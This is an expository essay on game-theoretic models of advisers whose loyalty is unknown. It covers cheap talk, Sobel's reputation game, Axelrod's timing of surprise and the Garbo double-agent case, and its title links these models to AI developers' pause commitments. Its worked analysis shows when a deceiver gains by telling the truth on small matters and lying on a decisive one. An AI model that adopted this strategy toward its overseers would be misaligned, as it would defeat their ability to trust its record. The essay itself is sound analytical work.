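# Advisers who tell the truth on small matters and deceive on a large one: the models, the evidence, and whether AI developers' pause commitments fit

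## What a listener can learn from an adviser whose loyalty is unknown

Economists who study credibility ask how far a listener should trust what an adviser says when the adviser's motives are uncertain. They use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In the basic model, the adviser knows a fact and reports on it, and the listener, who cannot observe the fact, has to act on the report.

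An intelligence officer who receives radio reports from an agent behind enemy lines cannot tell from the reports whether he is working for her or the enemy has caught and turned him. A true report does not settle the question, because an enemy who wants her to believe a lie next month has good reason to send her the truth today. German counter-intelligence did this to Moscow over captured Soviet transmitters in the Second World War. *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) uses that case to introduce its version of the problem. But if the officer ignores the reports and the agent is loyal, she loses the best information she has.

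### The terms

In this example, the agent is the *adviser* and the officer is the *listener*. The *state* is the fact known only to the adviser, such as whether the enemy will attack in the north or the south. The adviser's *type* is the private characteristic that determines what he wants. A loyal agent wants the officer to defend the right place, and a disloyal one wants her to defend the wrong place.

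The listener's *prior* is the probability she gives to each possibility before any report arrives. If she knows that the enemy has turned four of every five agents in the region, her prior that this one is loyal is 0.2. His *reputation* is the probability that he is loyal, updated with his record so far. The *stakes* of a decision are its weight in both parties' payoffs. The route of one patrol might have a weight of 1 and the site of the main defence a weight of 100.

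*Bayes' rule* is the formula for updating a probability with new evidence. The new probability that the adviser is loyal equals the old one, times the chance that a loyal adviser would have produced the evidence, divided by the overall chance of the evidence. Suppose the officer starts with a 0.2 probability that the agent is loyal, is sure that a loyal agent always tells the truth, and thinks a disloyal one does so half the time. If the first report proves true, the agent's reputation rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. If it proves false, the reputation falls to zero, because a loyal agent would never have sent a false report.

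*Cheap talk* is a message that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff and that the listener cannot verify when she receives it. "They will attack in the north" is cheap talk, unlike a captured map of the attack. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still matter a great deal because people respond to them.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither party could do better by changing only their own, and in which the listener's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule wherever it applies. An agent who always lies and an officer who always believes him are not in equilibrium, because once she understood how he behaves, she would do the opposite of what he advised. The definition is demanding because the listener must know how often a disloyal adviser would lie, even though she does not know whether she is facing one.

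### When costless messages carry information

Suppose first that the listener knows exactly what the adviser wants. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who does not. The employer has a demanding job that suits an able person and an undemanding job that suits a less able one. If the applicant would be happiest in the job that fits her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can take her at her word. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

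The case in between is harder, and it is the one that Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out. Let ability be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The employer wants to match the job to the applicant's true ability t, and the applicant would like the employer to act as if it were a little higher, t + b. An exact report cannot survive, since the applicant would add b to it, the employer would subtract b, and the applicant would add more. Sobel and Crawford showed that in every equilibrium the adviser reports, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in part of the original proof and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

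An applicant who would exaggerate an exact report may still give an honest vague one. Suppose she may report only "below c" or "above c". The employer will act on the middle of whichever interval she hears, c/2 or (1 + c)/2. For applicants on both sides of the cut-off to report truthfully, an applicant exactly at c must be indifferent between the two reports, so the value she wants the employer to act on, c + b, must lie halfway between the employer's two responses. This gives c = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the employer acts on 0.15 or 0.65. An applicant with ability 0.25 would like the employer to act on 0.35. She tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is.

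The adviser can convey less as b grows. She can use three intervals only if b is below 1/12, and she can't send any informative report once b reaches 1/4.

When the adviser's and listener's interests are directly opposed, so that whatever one gains the other loses, talking helps neither of them. The listener can always ignore the adviser, so she never has to accept less than she would get without him, and he can always send messages unrelated to the facts, so he never has to let her get more. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with noting the contrast between common and opposed interests as early as 1960, and describes the cases in between as the impetus for Sobel and Crawford's paper. Wolitzky adds that this result requires one party's gains to equal the other's losses, so two parties who merely rank the outcomes in opposite order may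 still have reason to share information.

Advice can also fail between friends. If the listener ignores everything the adviser says, he may as well talk at random, and if he talks at random, she is right to ignore him. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game in which both parties choose freely how to behave has one, although Farrell and Rabin regard it as absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie.

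### One decision, and an adviser who may be on either side

The intelligence officer should believe everything a loyal agent tells her and nothing a disloyal one tells her, but she does not know which kind she has. Ettinger and Jehiel base their experiment on a game with this uncertainty, and a single round of it is simple enough to solve by hand.

The state s is 0 or 1 with equal odds. The adviser sees it and sends a message, 0 or 1. The listener then picks a number a from 0 to 1 and loses w(a − s)², the stakes w times the square of her error. The adviser is loyal with probability p. A loyal adviser always tells the truth, and a disloyal adviser gains what the listener loses.

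Because the listener's loss is proportional to the squared error, she does best to hedge in proportion to her doubt. If she thinks the state is 1 with probability P, she minimizes her expected loss by picking a = P, and that loss is then wP(1 − P). With no adviser, she would pick 1/2 and lose w/4.

Let q be the probability that a disloyal adviser lies. A message is false only if the adviser is disloyal and lies, which happens with probability d = (1 − p)q. The listener therefore picks 1 − d after hearing 1, and d after hearing 0. The disloyal adviser then earns w(1 − d)² from a lie and wd² from the truth. He prefers to lie if d is below 1/2, prefers the truth if d is above 1/2, and is indifferent if d is 1/2.

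Suppose p is at least 1/2. If the disloyal adviser always lies, d equals 1 − p, which is no more than 1/2, so lying is his best choice and earns him wp². The listener knows that a disloyal adviser would lie, but for any p above 1/2 she still leans towards the message because it more likely came from a loyal adviser.

This breaks down when p is below 1/2. If the disloyal adviser always lied, d would exceed 1/2, the listener would lean away from whatever she heard, and he would do better by telling the truth. If he always told the truth, she would believe him completely, and a lie would earn him all of w. He therefore has to lie with probability q = 1/(2(1 − p)), which makes d exactly 1/2. The message then carries no information, so the listener picks 1/2 whatever she hears, and the disloyal adviser earns w/4.

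| Probability p that the adviser is loyal | How often a disloyal adviser lies | Listener's choice after hearing 1 | Disloyal adviser's gain | Listener's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25w | 0.25w |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25w | 0.25w |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25w | 0.25w |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64w | 0.16w |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90w | 0.05w |

At p = 0.8 the listener does better by listening to the adviser, with an expected loss of 0.16w rather than the 0.25w she would expect if she ignored him. Yet if he is disloyal she loses 0.64w, more than twice her loss from ignoring him. As p rises further, her expected loss keeps falling, but the damage a disloyal adviser can do keeps growing. She can't reason her way out of this risk, because it comes from the same trust that makes the advice useful.

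A disloyal adviser with a reputation of p = 0.2 lies five times in eight and achieves nothing by it. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, and deception as leaving the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have left her. By these definitions, the adviser with a reputation of 0.2 lies without deceiving, because the listener's beliefs do not change. A disloyal adviser with a reputation of 0.8 does deceive her, even though she knows the odds exactly and reasons correctly.

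The game assumes that the loyal adviser is honest. This assumption rules out a babbling equilibrium when p is above 1/2, because a listener who knows that most advisers tell the truth cannot sensibly ignore them. An adviser who shares the listener's interests but is free to say what he likes might behave differently.

### What the disloyal adviser wants

Economists have used several names for the two types of adviser, and the disloyal adviser's aim differs between some models. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) introduced the repeated game, in which an adviser can build a reputation and later exploit it. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Bénabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the game to advisers whose own information is imperfect, and *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) let the loyal adviser choose whether to be honest.

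| Work | Loyal adviser | Disloyal adviser | Aim of the disloyal adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel, 1985 model | friend | enemy | the opposite of the listener's |
| Bénabou and Laroque | honest | opportunistic | the opposite of the listener's |
| Morris | good | bad | as high an action as possible, whatever the facts |
| Ettinger and Jehiel | benevolent | malevolent | an action as far from the truth as possible |

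Morris's disloyal adviser wants the listener to take the same action whatever the state, much as a salesman wants a customer to buy whether or not she should. When there is only one decision, he always sends 1, so a message of 0 must come from a loyal adviser and is as reliable as that adviser's information. If advisers see the state without error (Morris allows for mistakes), a message of 1 means the state is 1 with probability 1/(2 − p), by Bayes' rule, where p is the probability that the adviser is loyal. That is 0.56 when p is 0.2 and 0.83 when p is 0.8. Some information gets through at any reputation above zero, whereas in the game with an outright enemy, none gets through at a reputation of one half or lower.

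Under either aim, an adviser who means to abuse trust benefits from having it. Every increase in the salesman's reputation raises the listener's response. For the enemy, an increase from 0.2 to 0.4 changes nothing in a single decision, but an increase from 0.2 to 0.8 raises his gain from 0.25w to 0.64w. On a decision with stakes of 100, that difference is 39, while no lie on a decision with stakes of 1 could gain him more than 1.

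## Why a disloyal adviser tells the truth on small matters

A disloyal adviser who expects to send several reports has to weigh what each lie gains him against the trust it could lose him. If the officer catches him lying about a patrol route, she will stop believing him about the main defence, where her trust could have gained him far more. Sobel studied this trade-off in *A Theory of Credibility* and argued that an adviser can show his reliability only through what he does, since a disloyal adviser would say "You can trust me" as readily as a loyal one.

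### How the repeated game works

Ettinger and Jehiel set out a version of Sobel's game. An adviser and a listener deal with each other for a fixed number of periods. Each period repeats the single decision solved earlier, with its own stakes and a new state unrelated to the previous ones. Both parties know all the stakes in advance. The listener learns the state at the end of each period, so she knows whether the last message was true before she hears the next one.

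The model assumes that loyal advisers always tell the truth, so one false message proves that the adviser is disloyal. The decision-maker then puts the probability that he is loyal at zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. From then on they play as known opponents. He tells the truth half the time, she picks 1/2 whatever he says, and he gains a quarter of the weight of every remaining period.

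A true message is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on what a disloyal adviser would have done in the same position. It is good evidence of loyalty if a disloyal adviser would probably have lied, but the listener learns nothing about loyalty if a disloyal adviser would certainly have told the truth too.

By lying, the adviser therefore loses the difference between what he could gain later with his reputation intact and the quarter he will get without it. Morris describes the early truths as an investment in reputation and the later lie as the exploitation of it. Sobel says that the adviser *cashes in* when he uses up his reputation by lying at the point where the listener's trust is worth most to him. Ettinger and Jehiel use *deceptive tactic* for the simplest version, in which the adviser tells the truth in every period before the decisive matter and lies on that one.

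In the standard reputation game, which Wolitzky (2024) presents in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a chain store faces a series of possible competitors and wants them to believe that it will fight any who enter. The store benefits from that belief as long as there are competitors to deter, and would happily keep its reputation forever. A disloyal adviser, by contrast, gains nothing from being thought honest forever, as Ettinger and Jehiel point out. If he always told the truth, he would serve the listener perfectly, so his reputation is valuable to him only if he eventually destroys it by deceiving the listener.

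The assumption that one false report destroys trust permanently matters. Wolitzky describes a model by Liu and Skrzypacz in which the people deciding whether to trust someone can see only his most recent conduct. An opportunist in this model exploits them whenever his visible record is clean, waits while their trust slowly recovers, and then exploits them again. One false report is also weaker evidence of disloyalty if loyal advisers make honest mistakes, as they do in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*.

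### A small matter and then a large one

A two-period game, simpler than the published models, can show how the size of the decisive matter affects a disloyal adviser's early conduct. The first matter has weight 1 and the second, decisive one has weight X. The listener's prior probability that the adviser is loyal is 1/2. Let q be the probability that a disloyal adviser lies on the first matter.

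The first message is false with probability q/2, so the listener picks a number q/2 away from it. A disloyal adviser who lies gains (1 − q/2)² on the first matter. The lie exposes him, so he gains X/4 on the second.

If he tells the truth, he gains only (q/2)² on the first matter, but his reputation improves. By Bayes' rule it rises from 1/2 to

(1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − q)/2) = 1/(2 − q).

This is never below 1/2, so lying is his best choice on the second and last matter. As in the single decision, the lie earns him the stakes times the square of his reputation, or X/(2 − q)².

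He can't do either of these things for certain. Suppose the listener expected every disloyal adviser to lie on the first matter. A true report would then convince her completely that the adviser was loyal, and a disloyal one could send it and gain the whole of X later. Suppose instead that she expected none of them to lie. She would believe the first report without reservation, and a true one would leave the adviser's reputation at 1/2, which is worth X/4 to him on the second matter. Since he gets X/4 there even after a lie, he might as well lie at once and take the extra 1. The equilibrium lies between these two cases, at the value of q that makes him indifferent:

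(1 − q/2)² + X/4 = (q/2)² + X/(2 − q)²

Expanding the first square and cancelling the q²/4 on each side leaves

1 − q + X/4 = X/(2 − q)².

As q rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so there is exactly one solution for each X.

| Weight X of the second matter | Chance that a disloyal adviser lies on the first | Adviser's reputation after a true first report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 94% |
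| 1 | 68% | 76% |
| 10 | 25% | 57% |
| 100 | 4% | 51% |

Substituting q = 0.25 checks the row for X = 10. The left side is 0.75 + 2.5 = 3.25, and the right side is 10/1.75², or about 3.27. The exact solution is a little under 0.25.

If we divide both sides by X, the term (1 − q)/X approaches zero as X grows. Then 1/(2 − q)² must approach 1/4, so q must approach zero, at a rate of roughly 4/X. Almost every disloyal adviser therefore tells the truth on the first matter when X is very large, and a listener who hears a true report still sees nearly even odds that the adviser is loyal, as she did at the start.

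So the larger the decisive matter, the weaker a clean record on small ones is as evidence of loyalty. The record is evidence only to the extent that a disloyal adviser would have spoiled it, and he is less willing to spoil it when he has more to gain from a later deception. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two weights. The listener learns a lot from a true report on a matter of weight 10 if the next matter also has a weight of 10, but very little if the next one has a weight of 100.

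Adding more small matters raises a truthful adviser's reputation, but slowly. If two matters of weight 1 come before a matter of weight 10, the same reasoning gives a reputation of about 59% after two true reports. With three small matters, it reaches about 61%. Most of the lying on small matters happens on the first one. A disloyal adviser who tells the truth there has a better reputation to lose, so he is even more likely to tell the truth on the next ones.

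### When every disloyal adviser waits

If the listener starts with a 1/2 probability that the adviser is loyal, there is always some chance that a disloyal adviser will give himself away early. He is certain to tell the truth on small matters and deceive on the decisive one only if the listener starts with more trust than that and the decisive matter is large enough.

Let p be the prior that the adviser is loyal, and suppose that every disloyal adviser tells the truth on the small matter and lies on the large one. The small matter then tells the listener nothing about loyalty, and the adviser's reputation is still p when the large one arrives. If p is at least 1/2, his lie there earns him Xp². Had he lied at the start instead, to a listener who fully believed him, he would have earned 1 + X/4. Waiting is at least as good for him if

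X(p² − 1/4) ≥ 1.

The decisive matter has to be at least about nine times as large as the small one when p = 0.6, 2.6 times when p = 0.8, and about 1.5 times when p = 0.95. A listener who is already fairly sure of her adviser therefore learns nothing from his honesty on a small matter when a much larger one is coming. Something similar happens early in the chain store game. Wolitzky explains that the store would fight any entrant in those periods whether or not it was the kind that always fights, so a fight would not change anyone's opinion of it.

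If the prior probability that an adviser is loyal is below one half, the deceptive tactic fails when every disloyal adviser follows it. Suppose one adviser in five is loyal and all the others follow the tactic. When the decisive matter comes, every adviser has a clean record and four in five are about to lie. As in the single decision, the listener would lean away from the message, so a disloyal adviser would do better by telling the truth. In Ettinger and Jehiel's account, deceivers can't outnumber the advisers who tell the truth.

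When loyal advisers are rare, some disloyal ones must either drop out before the decisive matter or tell the truth when it arrives. With p = 0.4 and X = 10, a disloyal adviser lies on the small matter 44% of the time, and a true report raises an adviser's reputation from 40% to 54%. As X grows without limit, the chance of an early lie falls towards one third. At that rate, early lies expose enough disloyal advisers that half of those with clean records are loyal.

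With p = 0.2, a single small matter can't expose enough of them. A disloyal adviser lies on it five times in eight, and a true report doubles his reputation to 0.4. In the single decision a reputation of 0.4 was worth no more than a reputation of zero, and the same holds here: the listener picks 1/2 both times, exactly as if she had no adviser. Ettinger and Jehiel's theory has the same general pattern over more periods. The share of advisers who follow the deceptive tactic should rise with the weight of the decisive matter and with the proportion of loyal advisers. (Their twenty-period laboratory game tests whether it does.)

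These results also show that a listener who understands the game has little to fear from a reputation built on small truths, because she discounts it. Her risk depends on how good her reasons were for trusting the adviser in the first place. At a prior of 1/2 and with X = 100, a disloyal adviser who has told the truth on the small matter gains about 26 by lying on the large one, compared with 25 if she had ignored him. The trust he earned by his early honesty is worth less than 1 to him. Otherwise, every disloyal adviser would tell the truth on the small matter. At a prior of 0.8 he gains 64, which is 39 more than if she had ignored him. All of that 39 comes from trust she already had, because at this prior every disloyal adviser tells the truth on the small matter, so doing so earns him no more trust.

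A listener who does not discount the adviser's record of true reports is in a worse position. Suppose she thinks that a disloyal adviser lies half the time, whatever the size of the matter. After one true report her trust rises from 1/2 to 2/3, though with X = 100 it should rise only to 51%, and after four true reports it is above 94%. A lie on the decisive matter would then gain the adviser about 89. The equilibrium rules this mistake out by assuming that the listener knows how often a disloyal adviser lies at each stage, which is a strong assumption if she has never met one.

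### What the listener gets from the early truths

A disloyal adviser who is waiting for his moment still gives accurate information in the meantime, and the listener can use it. Morris separates two benefits. Under the *discipline effect*, a disloyal adviser's concern for his reputation makes his present advice less misleading. Under the *sorting effect*, the listener learns something about the adviser's type, which helps her with later decisions. (Morris's third effect arises when loyal advisers may choose to shade the truth, which Sobel's game does not allow.)

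The two-matter example quantifies both. Suppose the listener consults a different adviser on each matter, and each adviser is loyal with probability 1/2. Neither will advise her again, so a disloyal one has no reason to earn her trust and always lies. The listener picks 1/2 and expects to lose a quarter of the stakes, as she would with no advice. The table compares this with keeping the same adviser for both matters.

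| Weight X of the second matter | Expected loss on the first matter: two advisers | Same adviser | Expected loss on the second matter: two advisers | Same adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2.50 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 25.00 | 24.99 |

Discipline reduces the listener's loss on the first matter, and sorting reduces it on the second. As the decisive matter becomes more important, the listener gets almost perfect advice about the patrol route but almost no help with the main defence. On average, she still does better than she would without an adviser.

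Those averages include the cases in which the adviser is loyal. If he is disloyal and X = 10, she loses 0.20 on the small matter, slightly less than the 0.25 she would have lost without advice. On the large one she loses 3.07 on average, against 2.50 without advice. His early honesty helps her, but by much less than his later lie harms her.

This balance depends on the stakes and on how far the parties' interests conflict. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) adapts a case from the economists Kreps and Wilson in which the trusting side comes out ahead even when the person it trusts does not share its preferences. The board of an organisation such as a trade union club has to appoint someone for each of five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board every term. A more able one is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board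 thinks there is a one in three chance that the able candidate prefers its policy. If he does not, he would still rather have the post than lose it.

The board would choose the safe candidate for a single term, but when there are five terms it appoints the able one for the first four. Even if he dislikes the board's policy, he follows it for three terms, follows it with probability 1/2 in the fourth, and abandons it in the fifth if he still has the post. The board replaces him after the fourth term if he broke with the policy, and otherwise reappoints him half the time. If the able candidate dislikes the policy, the board can expect 3 from the first three terms, 0.5 from the fourth and about 0.4 from the last. The total is 3.9, compared with 2.5 from five terms of the safe candidate.

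Salonen and Wiberg remark that the board is better off not knowing the candidate's type. If it knew he was the wrong type, it would never appoint him, and both sides would lose the good terms. Sobel drew a similar conclusion from his models and used it to justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But in the board example, all five terms count equally, and the candidate wants the salary as well as the policy. The enemy agent, by contrast, wants only to do harm, and one of his reports matters far more than the others.

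A listener who can choose the order and size of the matters she consults her adviser on can learn more about his loyalty before the largest one. Suppose she adds a matter of weight 4 between the ones of weight 1 and weight 10. With a prior of 1/2 that he is loyal, a disloyal adviser now always tells the truth on the first matter, so she learns nothing from that report. He lies on the middle one about half the time, because the last matter is only two and a half times as large, which makes waiting for it less attractive. If his report on the middle matter proves true, his reputation rises to 67%, which is higher than it would be after three true reports on matters of weight 1. However, a disloyal adviser may deceive her on this moderately important matter.

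*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a relationship in which one party sets the stakes and the adviser is unsure of the aims of the person receiving the advice. A manufacturer who knows the state of demand recommends a retail price to a retailer, who may share the manufacturer's aims or may want a price higher by an amount b. If the retailer ever departs from the manufacturer's preferred price, the manufacturer never tells it anything useful again. When the possible conflict is large (b above 1/2) and the retailer's reputation is poor enough, the best arrangement starts with small deliveries and increases them.

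The rate of increase again comes from an indifference condition, under which a biased retailer is equally willing to behave well or reveal itself at every step. By behaving well now, it gives up b² times the present stakes but gets accurate information in the next period, which is worth a quarter of the next stakes. The loss and the gain are equal if each period's stakes are 4b² times the last, so with b = 1 the stakes grow as 1, 4, 16. Because some biased retailers do reveal themselves, a retailer that has not done so gains in reputation as the deliveries grow. Atakan and colleagues list a loan model in Sobel's 1985 paper among the earlier examples of relationships that start small.

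### Liars who do not start honest

Ettinger and Jehiel open their paper with a remark adapted from the medieval commentator Rashi, that a falsehood will not hold up in the end unless it begins with a little truth. Sobel's theory is more conditional. A disloyal adviser begins with the truth when he expects a later lie to be worth enough more to him than a present one, and when enough advisers are loyal for the listener to believe him later. In the two-matter example with equal stakes, about two thirds of disloyal advisers lie on the first matter. If the second matter has only a tenth of the weight of the first, 94% of them do.

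The theory also gives a listener no reason to treat a clean record as a warning. In these examples a true report never lowers an adviser's reputation, because loyal advisers tell the truth at least as often as disloyal ones do. An officer who grows more suspicious of an agent with each accurate report is making the opposite mistake from the officer who trusts him completely after four. She would do better to ask what he would have gained and lost by lying each time.

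In the examples, both parties could work that out because they knew from the start which matter would be decisive. An agent behind enemy lines may have to decide whether to lie today without knowing whether a better opportunity will come.

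## How a disloyal adviser chooses the moment to deceive

A government that controls a double agent faces this uncertainty each time it drafts his next report. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, grouped double agents with broken codes, spies, new weapons and routines that a government suddenly changes. Each can surprise an opponent, but using it risks revealing it. The owner has to decide whether to take that risk now or save the resource for a more important occasion.

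A disloyal adviser's reputation is a resource of the same kind. In Sobel's repeated game, both parties know every stake in advance. In Axelrod's model, the resource's owner knows today's stakes and how often stakes of each size come up, but doesn't know when the next large one will arrive and can't influence the stakes.

### A threshold for using the resource

A dice game illustrates the problem of choosing when to deceive. In a version that fits the values Axelrod gives for his game, each roll costs $3.50, and the player may stop after any roll and collect $3 for each point on the die. A player who always stops at the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises this to $8.25, the highest possible average. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because it takes an average of six rolls, which cost $21, to win $18.

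Axelrod proved that the owner's best plan in his model is always to set a threshold, use the resource whenever the stakes reach it, and otherwise wait. A threshold may not be best in a broader class of models, where the present situation changes the odds of what comes next. If minor border incidents tend to come shortly before wars, for example, a minor incident may be a reason to wait.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapted the model and gave a formula for the value of such a resource. It compared the problem to that of a double agent, who may be worth saving for an important event but may become useless if the enemy discovers him first. The letters below are the paper's, and s, w and P mean different things here than in the single decision.

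| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | the stakes of the present occasion |
| T | the threshold: the owner uses the resource only if s is at least T |
| Pr(s≥T) | the probability that an occasion reaches the threshold |
| G(T) | the average stakes of the occasions that reach it, and so the average gain from one use |
| w | the discount factor, or the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period |
| S | the probability that the resource survives to the next period if the owner uses it now ("Stealth") |
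| P | the probability that it survives to the next period if the owner does not use it now ("Persistence") |
| V | the value of having the resource |

For a disloyal adviser, S is the chance that the listener still trusts him after a lie, and P is the chance that she still trusts and consults him after a true report. In Sobel's game, a lie always exposes him and the truth never does, so S is 0 and P is 1 until the last period.

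In any period there are two possibilities. If the stakes reach the threshold, the owner gains G(T) on average and keeps the resource with probability S. If they do not, he gains nothing now and keeps it with probability P. The value of the resource is therefore

V = Pr(s≥T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s≥T)] × wPV.

Collecting the terms in V gives

V = Pr(s≥T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T)w(P − S)].

The best threshold is the one that makes V largest. Suppose a fair die sets the stakes each year and w is 0.9. Suppose also that the resource never disappears while idle (P = 1) but has an even chance of surviving each use (S = 0.5). With a threshold of 4, half of all years qualify and the average gain in those years is 5, so V is 0.5 × 5 / (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5), or 7.69. Thresholds of 3 and 5 give 7.50 and 7.33, so 4 is best.

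Axelrod and Iliev repeated the calculation for lower values of P, keeping S at half of P each time.

| P | S | Best threshold | Value with the best threshold | Value if the owner never waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 | 6.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 3 | 6.52 | 5.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 2 | 5.27 | 5.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.66 | 3.66 |

When P is 0.1, the owner should use the resource at once, even for a stake of 1, because it will probably be gone next year whatever he does.

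A single choice shows the reason for these thresholds. Using the resource now is worth s + wSV, and keeping it is worth wPV, so the owner should use it when s is at least w(P − S)V, the future value he puts at risk. With P = 1 and S = 0.5, that value is 0.9 × 0.5 × 7.69, or about 3.5, so he should use the resource for a stake of 4 but not for a stake of 3. With P = 0.1, it is less than 0.2.

A higher P makes the owner more patient, but a higher S makes him less patient, because he can expect to use the resource again. With P fixed at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 when S is 0.1 to 1 when S is 0.7. If an adviser's first lie would certainly expose him (S is 0) and P is 1, he should wait for a 5.

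The danger of discovery may also depend on how much time passes. In a footnote crediting William Harris, Axelrod notes that an agent who runs the same risk each year runs more risk per occasion in peacetime, when important occasions are further apart. A government that expects a long peace may therefore do better to use the agent early, perhaps to influence how the enemy spends its defence budget.

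### Why rare, very large stakes favour patience

If every occasion has the same stakes, the owner gains nothing by waiting for a better one. Axelrod and Iliev argue that in international affairs, the most important events matter far more than typical ones. They illustrate this by changing the payoffs on the die from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P = 1 and S = 0.5, the owner now does best by waiting for one of the top two faces, a policy worth 32 under the formula. With the ordinary die, he would have accepted any of the top three.

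A more extreme case is closer to the problem of the enemy agent. Suppose that 99 periods in 100 bring a matter of weight 1, the remaining one brings a matter of weight 100, and any lie exposes the adviser. With w = 0.9, the formula implies that he should tell the truth on every ordinary matter as long as P is above about 0.56, even though the large matter is, on average, a hundred periods away. At P = 0.6, only about one such adviser in forty would still be in place when it came. The other thirty-nine would already have lost their positions for reasons other than lying, and their records would contain only true reports.

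A listener in this world would rarely see deception, but it would be disastrous when she did. Axelrod and Iliev warn potential victims not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because an opponent may be waiting for a larger occasion. Axelrod had suspected in 1979 that leaders make this mistake, and that they may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. He also suggested that better technology for observing an opponent could increase the potential for deception. This could happen, for example, if having more observations of routine behaviour led a government to rely on them more.

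Distrusting everyone when the stakes are high does little to solve the problem. The sociologist Erving Goffman had written that at sufficiently high stakes it might seem that nothing should be trusted, and Axelrod replied that something has to be. The officer defending a coast, for example, has to rely on some information when she decides where to put her troops.

An owner who waits may also have to accept losses that the resource could have prevented. Axelrod cites the German bombing of Coventry in 1940. The writer Anthony Cave Brown maintained that Britain knew of the raid from decoded German messages and chose not to act on the warning, to hide its ability to read them. The historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disputed this.

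### When the listener knows that an enemy may be waiting

In this model the owner calculates but the opponent does not, since P and S are fixed numbers. An opponent who understood the problem would adjust her trust over time. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) studies such an opponent in a related setting: a commander who does not know whether an enemy spy can read her orders. She learns a new fact in each period and does best to send orders that fit it. Misleading orders might fool the spy, but they reduce her payoff by c. A spy who is listening can exploit what he learns, but doing so reveals that he is listening.

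If the commander puts the chance that the spy is listening at c or less, she sends only honest orders, and a listening spy strikes immediately. If her suspicion is well above c, both act unpredictably, so she sometimes sends misleading orders, and he sometimes strikes and sometimes pretends to know nothing. Each period without a strike reduces her suspicion and makes her orders more reliable, so he has more to gain from striking later. But he is never certain to wait in any given period, because if she knew that he would not strike, she would send honest orders, and he would then want to strike.

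Every period in this model has the same stakes, so under Axelrod and Iliev's formula the spy would have no reason to wait. Here he may wait because the commander is becoming less careful. A disloyal adviser can thus wait for two separate reasons, because a larger matter is coming or because the listener is becoming more trusting. Bils and colleagues open their paper with a recollection by the tennis player Andre Agassi, who had learned to read an opponent's serve. He said the difficult part was hiding this for most of a match and saving it for a point that could decide the match.

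The analysis doesn't predict when the deception will happen. But it implies that a long period of truthful advice should only partly reassure the listener, since a disloyal adviser who is waiting to deceive her would also tell the truth until then.

### Garbo and the Normandy landings

The most famous double agent to wait for a decisive matter was Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard who worked for Britain during the Second World War under the code name Garbo. The Germans believed he ran a spy network for them in Britain. According to HistoryNet, he invented at least 27 agents, and the Germans paid for them all.

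Garbo's British controllers made him credible by mixing true reports with invented ones. In November 1942 he wrote to the Germans about convoys bound for the Allied landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked before the landings, but the British made sure it arrived too late to be of any use. They planned something similar for the Normandy landings on 6 June 1944, when Garbo was to radio a warning a few hours before the first troops came ashore. The German station did not answer in time, so the warning gave away even less than the British had intended. These true reports did Britain almost no harm, yet the Germans could check them against events.

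The decisive lie was part of a much larger plan, Operation Bodyguard, to mislead Germany about the time and place of the invasion. According to English Heritage, which looks after historic sites in England, a secret group of officers called the London Controlling Section began planning the operation in July 1943. One part, Fortitude South, was meant to make the Germans expect an attack at the Pas-de-Calais, the French coast nearest to England. Three days after the Normandy landings, Garbo reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack was still to come. Germany kept its 15th Army near Calais while the Allies in Normandy were vulnerable.

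The British acted like an adviser who waits for high stakes before deceiving. J. C. Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised the double agents, later wrote that the committee had long hoped to use them for one great deception. But the case does not fully fit Sobel's game. Garbo's record was never purely true, because his network was a fiction from the start. He needed a record that was true wherever the Germans could check it.

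The decisive lie also left Garbo unexposed, and Germany awarded him the Iron Cross that summer. The attack on Calais never came, but a change of plan could explain that as well as a lie could. A false prediction about someone else's intentions is safer than a false report of a fact, because the listener may never learn what those intentions were. In the formula, Garbo's S turned out to be high, although his controllers could not have counted on that.

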